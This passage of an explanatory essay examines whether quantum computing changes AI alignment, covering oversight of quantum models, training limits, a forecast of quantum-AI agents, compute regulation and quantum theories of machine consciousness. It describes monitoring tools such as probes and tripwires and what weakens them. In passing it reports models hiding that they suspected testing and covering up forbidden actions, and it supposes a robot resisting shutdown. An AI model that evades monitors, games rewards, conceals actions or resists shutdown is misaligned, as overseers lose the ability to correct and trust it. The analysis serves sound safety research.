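4. Quantum expertise is therefore unlikely to remove the main obstacles to alignment, though it might one day make a safe algorithm fast enough to compete with unsafe ones.

A faster algorithm can't solve "do what your users intend" because that goal has no exact definition. When Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring, the problem had long been exactly defined. Sevilla and Moreno cite Tang's recommendation algorithm as a rare case of quantum research inspiring a new classical method, but that algorithm also solved a problem that others had already defined.

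They expected quantum computing to give AI developers more computing power but no new insight. That could still be harmful, because developers with enough computing power might search blindly for programs that score well instead of designing them, and might understand the resulting programs less.

### Three heuristics and four exceptions

Sevilla and Moreno reduce quantum computing to three heuristics:

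- Speedup: a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, so researchers can treat it as an accelerator.
- Obfuscation: nobody can efficiently read the full state of a quantum computer while it runs.
- Isolation: a quantum computer can't affect the outside world without part of its state becoming classical.

They also divide alignment work into incentive design (building an agent with good goals) and active oversight (monitoring an agent and intervening). The speedup heuristic implies that quantum computing hardly matters for incentive design, because a design that is safe only while the agent lacks computing power isn't really safe on any hardware. The possible exceptions all involve active oversight.

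A tripwire is an alarm that goes off when an agent tries to tamper with its reward. An alarm that reads the agent's internal state might not work on a quantum computer. Sevilla and Moreno suggest building the alarm into the quantum program, as a qubit that flips if something forbidden happens in any branch. If that qubit had a one-in-a-million chance of reading 1, detecting it would take about a million runs with ordinary repetition, but about a thousand with amplitude estimation, a relative of Grover's search. Someone would still have to define "forbidden" precisely enough to program it.

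Two more exceptions require an overseer who has a quantum computer and an agent that doesn't. The overseer could use the quantum computer to check the agent's work, or to generate rewards that the agent can't easily work out how to game. Sevilla and Moreno were unsure whether overseers could reliably keep an agent away from quantum computers.

The last exception is detecting unwanted side effects. Contact with the outside world makes part of a quantum state classical, but an overseer can't reliably detect unauthorised actions by looking for that change. A qubit that always reads 0 may never have touched the outside world, because every branch of the computation may agree on 0. Checking also disturbs the state. Isolation doesn't contain an agent either, since the agent can still act on the world, though it loses some of its superposition by doing so.

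### Alignment research in 2026

Sevilla and Moreno thought these exceptions mattered little because most alignment research in 2019 was incentive design. Active oversight is now much more important. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic more urgently needs to inspect models' internal activity because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

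A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers and raises an alarm if the total is too high. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have started to deploy such probes, but that more advanced methods aren't ready for broad safety-critical use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If advanced models ran on quantum hardware, developers might lose some of these tools.

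The claim that alignment mainly lacks formalisation also needs updating. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and began working directly on safety problems, measuring progress by experiment. Researchers have not formalised alignment, but they have found useful work that does not depend on it. Those experiments need computing power, so a faster computer could help alignment research today. A quantum computer would not speed them up, because they run large classical networks, for which no known quantum speedup would outweigh its overhead.

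In 2026, AI systems running on ordinary chips solved many precisely stated mathematical problems, including some about quantum computing. Alignment researchers therefore already have a powerful tool for speeding up work on any problem they can formalise.

### What overseers could read in a quantum model

No one can read the full quantum state of a running quantum model, but most of the model is classical. The program is a list of gates, and training produces a list of rotation angles. With ordinary data, the inputs and outputs are classical too. An overseer can copy all of these and run the model on any test. In *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning*, Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues (2024) conclude that the no-cloning theorem limits what quantum models can do more than it limits what people can explain about them.

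The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown states, so an overseer who knows the program and the input can prepare the same state again, stop the circuit halfway and measure it. Repeating this enough times gives a good estimate of the probability of any one measurement result. Identical runs pass through identical states, so the estimate also reveals something about the run that produced the original answer. Learning about that run is harder if the circuit makes measurements with random results along the way. If 20 such measurements each gave 0 or 1 with equal probability, only about one rerun in a million would follow the same path as the original. If the input is an unknown quantum state from an experiment, the overseer needs more copies from the source.

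Recording the complete internal state of a large quantum circuit is infeasible. Describing 50 qubits at a single step takes 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each. By contrast, the internal state of the largest Llama 3 model at one layer is about 16,000 numbers per token, which fit in 32 kilobytes and are already computed when the model runs.

Gil-Fuster and colleagues designed two ways to explain a quantum model's predictions. One uses the fact that the output is a sum of waves in the input, and it runs efficiently. The other traces the prediction backwards through the layers, as a common method for neural networks does, but it stores intermediate states and soon needs an impractical amount of memory. Explanations that rely on slopes also fail on barren plateaus, where the slopes are too small to measure. But quantum models are in some ways easier to explain than neural networks,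 because their gates act linearly and their outputs change smoothly with the input.

Probes would carry over to quantum models better than verbal descriptions would. An overseer could choose a measurement that acts as a probe, and classical shadows could estimate the results of many such measurements together. But the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to produce verbal descriptions learns by reconstructing a model's full internal state, which nobody could write down for a large quantum circuit.

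Overseers can sometimes replace a quantum model with a classical one. *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models* (2022) introduced the idea of a classical model that reproduces a trained quantum model's outputs. *Shadows of quantum machine learning* (2023) covers classical models that rely on information gathered in advance from a quantum computer. A classical replacement is easy to test, but its internals may not show how the quantum model works. It may also make the quantum model unnecessary. *Shadow models of a quantum model for cloud cover* (2026) points out that if the replacement can also learn directly from the original data, the quantum model has to outperform a replacement trained that way to justify its use.

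In *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning*, Gili and Bradshaw (2026) propose avoiding the problem by choosing models whose mathematical structure guarantees sensible behaviour in a particular field. That may be easier now than later, because nobody yet depends on a large quantum model.

### Training and the choice of learning methods

The difficulty of reading intermediate states also makes quantum models harder to train. In a classical network, finding the gradient for all the weights takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. In *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (2023), Abbas, King and colleagues proved that no general method can come close to this efficiency when the input is an unknown quantum state and the learner measures one copy at a time. They had no such proof for ordinary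 variational circuits, but no known method for them reached that efficiency.

Under those methods, the time to compute one gradient grows with the square of the number of parameters. Abbas and colleagues estimate that this could take a day for fewer than 10,000 parameters. With the same scaling, a billion parameters would take about 27 million years. They also found that a classical random process with adjustable steps does not have this problem, so the slowdown comes from being unable to read a quantum state and then continue the computation, rather than from randomness.

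They designed a partial remedy that measures several copies together, gently enough to reuse them. It cuts the number of quantum operations to roughly the number of settings, but needs a classical description that grows exponentially with the number of qubits, which is manageable for 20 to 40 qubits. *Quantum neural network equipped with backpropagation on a qudit processor* (2026) describes backpropagation on trapped-ion hardware, but a version that carries the errors backwards as quantum states is only a possible extension.

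A large quantum model that overseers can't inspect would therefore also be very hard to train with today's methods. A breakthrough in training would probably help overseers too, because training and inspection both require extracting information about intermediate states without rerunning the computation for each value. This is a reason to worry less about the obfuscation heuristic, but it doesn't prove that models that are hard to inspect will always be hard to train.

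One reader of Sevilla and Moreno's article replied that we should focus on how quantum hardware would change machine learning, rather than on the state of the computer. The reader expected the main use to be quantum annealing, perhaps for optimising a few hundred to a few thousand bits at a time, and admitted that the consequences for alignment were hard to predict. The general point is a good one, although annealing may offer no more than a Grover-like speedup, which shrinks further when many machines share the work.

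Oversight of AI depends partly on features of today's models that developers could abandon. Taylor and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts, note that current systems often reason in readable text and store their memories as text. Quantum hardware could weaken oversight by leading developers to choose designs without these features, even if every internal state were readable. So far, quantum models have not done well enough on ordinary data to give developers a reason to switch. New classical designs that reason or remember without text are a more immediate risk.

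### The prediction of quantum-AI agents by 2030

Mauritz Kop takes nearly the opposite view in *Quantum Event Horizon*, a June 2025 essay on Futurium, a European Commission website. Kop expects AI agents to become "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years", or between mid-2028 and mid-2030, and argues that controlling them will require new methods. The essay gives no hardware forecast, cost estimate or experiment to support the date. Kop cites a belief among "many experts" that human-level AI will need quantum computing, but AI has since advanced a long way without it.

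The date is more plausible for some meanings of "quantum-AI agent" than for others.

| Meaning | Likely date |
|---|---|
| An agent that sends tasks to a quantum computer | Possible now, since companies rent out quantum processors |
| An agent that uses a quantum computer to break common encryption | Early 2030s, if hardware roadmaps slip only slightly |
| An agent that thinks better or faster because it runs on a quantum computer | No known method, and today's AI arithmetic would rarely break even before 2050 |

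Early work fits the first meaning best. In *Quantum Agents*, Sultanow, Tehrani and colleagues (2025) built three proof-of-concept prototypes of agents that combine AI with quantum computing. If the agent is a language model that uses a quantum computer as a tool, overseers can still read its written reasoning and memory, the programs it submits and the results it gets back.

In *Quantum AGI*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) consider an agent whose memory and beliefs are quantum states. They compare it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by copying its record of the past and exploring possible futures. A quantum agent could not copy an unknown state to plan this way or to back itself up, and inspecting its state would change it. These limits would be a problem for overseers, but they would also make it harder for the agent to replicate or rewrite itself, both of which worry alignment researchers.

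These limits apply only to what an agent keeps in an unknown quantum state, and it has little reason to keep much there. Perrier and Bennett note that, unless error correction extends them, quantum states on current hardware typically last microseconds to milliseconds, far less time than an agent needs to deal with its surroundings. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that an existing formal model of quantum agents does not specify how they would use tools, outside systems or long-term memory.

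Two of Kop's reasons for alarm are weak. One is that people can't oversee trillions of operations per second. A single GPU already does far more than that, while a fault-tolerant quantum computer might do about 20,000 logical operations per second. The other is that entanglement could let agents communicate as a single mind. Entanglement produces correlations but can't carry a message by itself, so the agents would still need ordinary communication links.

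Kop's proposed controls include a switch that destroys the superposition in a rogue agent's quantum processor. This would stop the quantum calculation but leave the classical part of the agent running, and cutting off the agent's access to the processor would have the same effect. Kop also proposes "Quantum-Resistant Constitutional AI", a set of written principles rigorous enough that a quantum computer couldn't find loopholes in them. Writing such principles would require a precise statement of alignment, which researchers still lack. Lindsey mentions misbehavior by ordinary, non-quantum models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Kop's more conventional proposals, such as regular audits and designing agents to accept correction and shutdown, would be useful for these models too.

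### Ownership and compute rules

Only a few companies and research groups build large quantum computers, and one of them, Google, also develops leading AI models. Sevilla and Moreno asked whether this concentration could affect the race to build advanced AI. It would if quantum computers gave AI a large advantage, but current evidence gives little reason to expect that. Concentration could also make the machines easier to monitor than GPUs, which are far more numerous. But companies rent out their machines over the internet, so a register of owners would miss most users, and regulators would need the companies to report who ran which programs.

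Rules that count classical operations would miss quantum ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with fractional parts. A quantum gate isn't a floating-point operation. Even if it counted as one, a quantum computer doing 20,000 logical operations per second would need about 16 trillion years to reach the threshold.

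Counting the classical operations needed to simulate a quantum computation would cause the opposite problem. Simulating a circuit with 75 qubits and 1,000 gates by updating every amplitude would take nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, even though the quantum computer would finish in a twentieth of a second and the circuit might have nothing to do with AI. The count would also fall whenever someone found a better simulation method.

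This gap in the rules matters little as long as AI training stays on classical chips. If a quantum computer helped design better classical chips, another possibility Sevilla and Moreno raise, the usual counts would still include the extra computing power. The gap would become serious if someone found a quantum algorithm that replaced most of the work of training a large model.

Kop suggests an "Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Futurium's *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* warns that American security policy and Chinese technical standards could split global rules, and that export controls are making this worse. Inspectors could record how many logical qubits each machine has and how often its gates fail. Those figures would indicate who might soon break encryption, but very little about who has the most capable or dangerous AI. Stanford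 Law School's *Why Quantum AI Won’t Be Regulated Like Classical AI* (2026) likewise predicts that regulation of quantum AI will centre on security, because the threat to encryption is the most pressing.

Some measures of AI progress would work on any hardware. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how developers allocate their computing power. Only the measure of computing power would need to be redefined for quantum machines.

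## Claims that quantum effects make AI conscious or ethical

Some people expect quantum computers to give AI a different kind of mind, with feelings, free will or better moral judgement. Pew Research Center's *Could a quantum leap someday aid ethical AI?* (2021) collected experts' guesses about whether quantum computing would help to make AI ethical. The more ambitious claims, there and elsewhere, come in four forms:

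- Superposition lets a machine hold conflicting moral views at once. Greg Sherwin of Singularity University told Pew that humans can hold paradoxes in their minds and binary computers can't, though he also thought that the choice of hardware had no bearing on ethical AI.
- Entanglement gives machines empathy. The physicist and novelist David Brin mentioned this idea to Pew but called it "totally science fictional". *I, Quantum Robot* (2008) imagines "awake" robots that become entangled with one another.
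- Quantum indeterminacy gives machines free will. The most careful version comes from Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*
- Quantum processes make machines conscious, and consciousness gives them a moral sense. The first half of this claim has serious defenders, including the physicist Roger Penrose.

People often link these claims because of how philosophers define a moral agent. According to *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020), the standard definition requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and conscious experience. If quantum physics supplied the last two, a rational machine would seem to qualify as a moral agent.

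### The computability argument

The main argument against all four claims assumes that a quantum computer can't compute anything a classical computer couldn't compute with enough time, and that a disposition to act well consists of what a system would do in each situation it might face. If both assumptions are true, a classical computer with a source of random numbers could have the same disposition as any quantum computer, and quantum hardware would add only speed and randomness. One developer told Pew that an AI algorithm, like any other program, should give equivalent results on different hardware.

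A classical computer can reproduce the behavior of any single quantum machine that starts in a known state, receives ordinary data and obeys standard quantum mechanics. It can calculate the probability of each possible response, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. But a car that calculates too slowly to brake in time doesn't have the same disposition as one that brakes in time. Quantum speed could therefore matter if acting well required solving a problem with a large quantum speedup. Predicting a drug's side effects might be such a problem, because it can involve simulating molecules. Solving it faster would improve the machine's knowledge but not its aims, and the same prediction could be used to poison someone.

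Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove, that human understanding does something no algorithm can do. He looks for the source of this ability in undiscovered physics. Even if he is right, the quantum computers that companies are building would not have this ability, because they rely on standard quantum mechanics.

The second premise is harder to defend as a full account of goodness. It can distinguish someone who keeps a promise from loyalty from someone who does so for fear of getting caught, because their dispositions include how they would act if nobody could catch them. But suppose two machines would act identically in every possible case, and only one is conscious. Many philosophers would say that only the conscious machine deserves moral credit, and that people have duties to it that they don't have to the other.

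The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a machine deserves praise or protection, but it does apply to alignment, which concerns what a system does, including when nobody is watching. Computer scientist David Karger told Pew that faster computers won't help people understand ethics, which is similar to what Sevilla and Moreno argued about alignment.

### Superposition and moral judgement

Suppose a care robot has to choose between telling a comforting lie and staying silent. It gives 60% weight to a moral view under which the lie scores 10 and silence scores 8, and 40% weight to a stricter view under which the lie scores −100 and silence scores 0. The weighted scores are −34 for the lie and 4.8 for silence, so the robot stays silent every time.

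Now suppose the robot instead decides by measuring a qubit that has a 60% chance of reading "lie" and a 40% chance of reading "silence". The qubit acts as a biased coin and contains no information about how wrong the lie would be. A quantum computer could do the weighing properly, but it would use the same arithmetic as a pocket calculator.

Amplitudes also have signs, which have no obvious moral meaning. The states (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 both give 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the two outcomes stood for two moral views, both states would be evenly divided between them. But after a Hadamard gate, the first state always gives 0 and the second always gives 1. A designer could choose the signs so that bad decisions cancel out, but only after defining which decisions are bad.

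*Quantum deliberating machines* (2025) proposes a more elaborate design, in which quantum registers for control, memory, system and policy evolve together. It interprets the branches of the superposition as alternatives under consideration. The design may be an interesting way to organise a computation, but the designer still has to choose the operations that favour one alternative over another.

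Quantum Quill's blog post *Quantum AI Alignment* claims that superposition could let a quantum AI pursue contradictory goals until someone measured them, so an audit might change its values. A designer can avoid this by storing the goals in ordinary bits, which auditors can read without changing them.

Quantum cognition is a separate field with a confusing name. Its researchers use the mathematics of quantum theory to model human judgement, such as how one survey question changes people's answers to a later one. In a simple model, a person's opinion is an arrow in a plane. The chance that they answer yes to a question is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the question's "yes" direction. Answering turns the arrow to point in the direction of the answer given.

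Suppose the "yes" directions for questions A and B are at 0° and 45°, and the arrow starts at 60°. A person who hears A first says yes to it 25% of the time. If B comes first, answering it moves the arrow to 45° or 135°, and the chance of a yes to A rises to 50%. This model doesn't describe the physics of the brain, and an ordinary computer can run it. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* notes that a similar formal structure doesn't imply the same physical mechanism.

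### Entanglement and empathy

Suppose two distant robots each hold one qubit of the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and the first robot is in trouble and needs to alert the second. If the first robot measures its qubit, the joint results are 00 or 11 with equal probability, so the second robot measures 0 half the time. If the first robot applies a Hadamard gate before measuring, the state becomes (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩)/2. All four joint results are now equally likely, and the second robot still measures 0 half the time.

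Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explains that nothing done to one of two entangled particles alone can change the probabilities of measurement outcomes for the other. One robot therefore can't use entanglement to learn how another feels, but it could use an ordinary radio link.

However, entanglement can improve coordination. In a game that Aaronson describes, two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit and answer with a bit of their own. They win if their answers differ when both received 1 and match in all other cases. Classical players win at most 75% of the time, but players who share entangled qubits can win about 85%.

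This is an exception to the first premise of the computability argument, because two separated classical machines can't reproduce these results without exchanging messages. But better coordination wouldn't make two robots more ethical, since it would help them commit a robbery as much as carry out a rescue.

### Indeterminacy and free will

Neven and colleagues begin their 2021 argument with the fact that behaviour that keeps us alive, such as eating and resting, usually feels good. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, evolution could just as easily have made healthy behaviour feel unpleasant. They think the simplest explanation is that living things can choose what feels good.

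They then argue that physics leaves room for such choices. No computer could calculate the probabilities of all the outcomes of a circuit with about 100 qubits and 1,000 gates, so an observer can't rule out that the system "chose" the outcome. They call this Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight, who studied uncertainty that people can't express as agreed probabilities.

Neven and colleagues accept that randomness is not enough to make a choice free. A child who always picks vanilla ice cream may be choosing freely even though her choice is predictable. If a die picks the flavour, the result is unpredictable, but the child has not chosen it.

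The weak part of the argument is the step from incalculable probabilities to freedom. The circuit fixes an exact probability for every outcome, whether or not anyone can calculate it. The difficulty of calculating these probabilities is no more a sign of freedom than the difficulty of a huge multiplication, which has a definite answer even if nobody has worked it out.

Aaronson also imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from radioactive decay. If an engineer replaced the radioactive material with a program that imitated it, hardly anyone would say that the robot had lost its free will. Quantum randomness therefore doesn't seem to have given the robot free will.

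Aaronson takes a different kind of unpredictability seriously, though he remains sceptical of it. Brains might amplify tiny disturbances from particles in unknown quantum states, which nobody could measure without destroying them. In that case, nobody could give reliable probabilities for a person's choices, even with unlimited computing power. He calls this freedom rather than free will. A quantum computer would have little of this freedom, because it normally starts with every qubit set to 0 and uses error correction to remove outside disturbances.

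Neven and colleagues also suggest an experiment. A quantum processor would prepare a state in which every outcome in a certain set should be equally likely, and researchers would check whether some came up too often. They expect most of their peers to consider this a poor use of time. A lasting pattern that noise couldn't explain would be an important discovery in physics. But physicists would then add a new force to their equations, as Neven and colleagues acknowledge, and the outcomes would become more predictable.

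### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The best-known quantum theory of consciousness is orchestrated objective reduction, which Penrose developed with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose proposed that a superposition collapses by itself when its alternatives differ enough in their gravity. The collapse takes a time t = ħ/E_G, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E_G is an energy that measures the gravitational difference. According to the theory, collapses in microtubules, thin protein tubes inside cells, produce moments of experience.

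*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) explains that the original version had 40 collapses per second, to match a rhythm in brain waves. Each collapse required about 20 billion tubulins, the proteins that form microtubules, to stay in superposition together for 25 milliseconds.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the warm, wet surroundings would destroy such a state in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, 250 billion times too soon. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in the theory. Their corrected figure of 10 to 100 microseconds was still at least 250 times too short, but they argued that ordered water and other features of cells could protect the state for longer.

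Hameroff and Penrose have since considered much faster collapses. If each took 10⁻⁷ seconds, the superposition would have to last far less time but include about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

Recent experiments have made microtubules more interesting. Ma and Wang report that energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along them, farther than a simple classical model easily explains. They also report that anaesthetics shortened this distance. Rats became harder to anaesthetise after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules, and researchers found similar effects in mice.

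These results are a long way from confirming the theory. A distance of 6.6 nanometres is about a quarter of a microtubule's width, while the theory requires a coordinated state across a vast number of proteins. Most of the evidence for quantum effects comes from microtubules outside living brains. Microtubules also transport materials inside neurons, so the drug could have affected anaesthesia through ordinary chemistry.

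Even if physicists found these collapses in the brain, they would still have to explain why a collapse feels like anything. Ma and Wang point out that the theory has no clear rule for deriving a particular experience, such as seeing red, from a particular quantum event. Aaronson similarly asks why a conscious quantum computer would be any less mysterious than a conscious classical one.

### Neven's proposed tests

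Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, propose that experience arises when a superposition forms, not when it collapses. If collapse caused experience, measuring one of several entangled qubits could cause an experience in the others far away, and people could use this to send signals faster than light. They also suggest that entanglement explains why sights, sounds and feelings combine into one experience. They propose three kinds of test:

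1. Compare forms of the anaesthetic gas xenon that are chemically identical but have different nuclei. In a 2018 study of 80 mice, the two forms whose nuclei have a quantum property called spin were about 30% less potent than the two without it. Neven and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison on fruit flies and on lab-grown brain tissue.
2. Connect two qubits only through a piece of biological tissue. If the qubits become entangled, the tissue must have quantum properties too.
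3. Link a person's brain to a quantum computer so that the two become entangled, and ask whether the person's experience becomes richer.

The xenon test is the most practical. A repeatable effect would show that nuclear spin matters to anaesthesia, which would be surprising, but it would not show that superpositions produce experience. The second test could show that tissue can carry entanglement, but not that brains use it to think.

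The third comes closest to testing the conjecture, though nobody knows how to build the link. It would also need a comparison with a classical link that sends the brain similar signals, because any new stimulation might make experience seem richer.

*Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen, 2021) considers the reverse idea, that consciousness causes collapse. Simple versions fail because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement stops a system from changing. A brain that constantly collapsed its own state could never go from unconscious to conscious. More complex versions avoid this problem, and experiments with quantum computers could in principle test them.

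These theories disagree on whether a quantum computer would be conscious. Under Neven and colleagues' 2024 theory, even a simple quantum circuit would have some experience. The atoms in an ordinary computer chip presumably would too, since they also form superpositions.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson speculates that a conscious system might have to keep turning microscopic events into permanent records. An error-corrected quantum computer has to avoid doing this to the data it protects, so on this view a mind simulated on one would not be conscious.

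*What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026) argues that a purely quantum mind would need a form of awareness other than the one described by global workspace theory, a leading classical account of consciousness. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain copies it to many of its parts, but unknown quantum states can't be copied.

### Consciousness and good conduct

Even if one of these theories is right, and a quantum AI is conscious in a way that a classical AI can't be, that doesn't mean it will behave well. Humans are conscious, and some are cruel. A machine that had felt pain might understand people's pain better, but that understanding can also help a torturer. To behave well, the machine would also have to care about people, and none of these theories explains why it would.

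In 2021, Neven and colleagues sketched a robot that would use error correction to keep a "happy" quantum state stable. Wrong answers on a classification task would disturb that state, giving the robot a reason to classify correctly. Its designers could choose any task, including picking targets for a weapon. The robot might also resist shutdown to keep its happy state stable.

Consciousness would matter more for how people should treat the machine. *Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (2023) suggests that its interpretation of quantum theory could lead to a "quantum AI ethics", because people often see consciousness as a reason to give something moral status.

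The forum post *if superpositions can suffer* conjectures that a quantum computer's capacity for suffering might grow exponentially with its size. If so, one built in the near future could suffer more than all life on Earth has in four billion years. But the number of amplitudes in a state is poor evidence of suffering. Describing the probabilities for a box of coins can take just as many numbers, and people don't conclude from this that the coins suffer.

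### Uncopyable minds

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson gives a reason quantum physics might matter morally that doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. He imagines simulated human brains running on ordinary computers. Deleting one of several identical copies would be at worst like damaging property, because someone could restore it from another. But deleting the last copy would be like murder, because it would destroy a unique store of knowledge and experience.

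Human brains may be impossible to copy in this way. If a person's identity depends on molecular details in unknown quantum states, the no-cloning theorem rules out an exact copy. An accurate enough copy may be possible if identity depends only on neurons and their connections, but nobody knows which is true.

This idea would not automatically give a quantum AI a special moral status, since its developers could usually prepare the same state again. Being impossible to copy isn't enough either, since a stray photon in an unknown state can't be copied. Aaronson's rule therefore also considers how valuable something is and how hard it would be to replace.

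The rule's implications for suffering are less clear. A backup doesn't help a mind that is in pain now. Aaronson suggests that someone could "untorture" the victim of a fully reversible simulation by running it backwards. This works only if erasing every trace of the pain means the pain never happened, which many people would deny.

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson applies the idea to alignment. He proposes teaching AI systems to protect beings that nobody can copy and to defer to their wishes, though he isn't sure this would help.

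The proposal needs no quantum computer, because the quantum effects would be in human brains and the AI could run on ordinary chips. Developers would still have to make the AI accept the rule, using the same imperfect training methods they use for other values. An AI that valued people only because they were impossible to copy might stop valuing them if it learned how to copy a brain.
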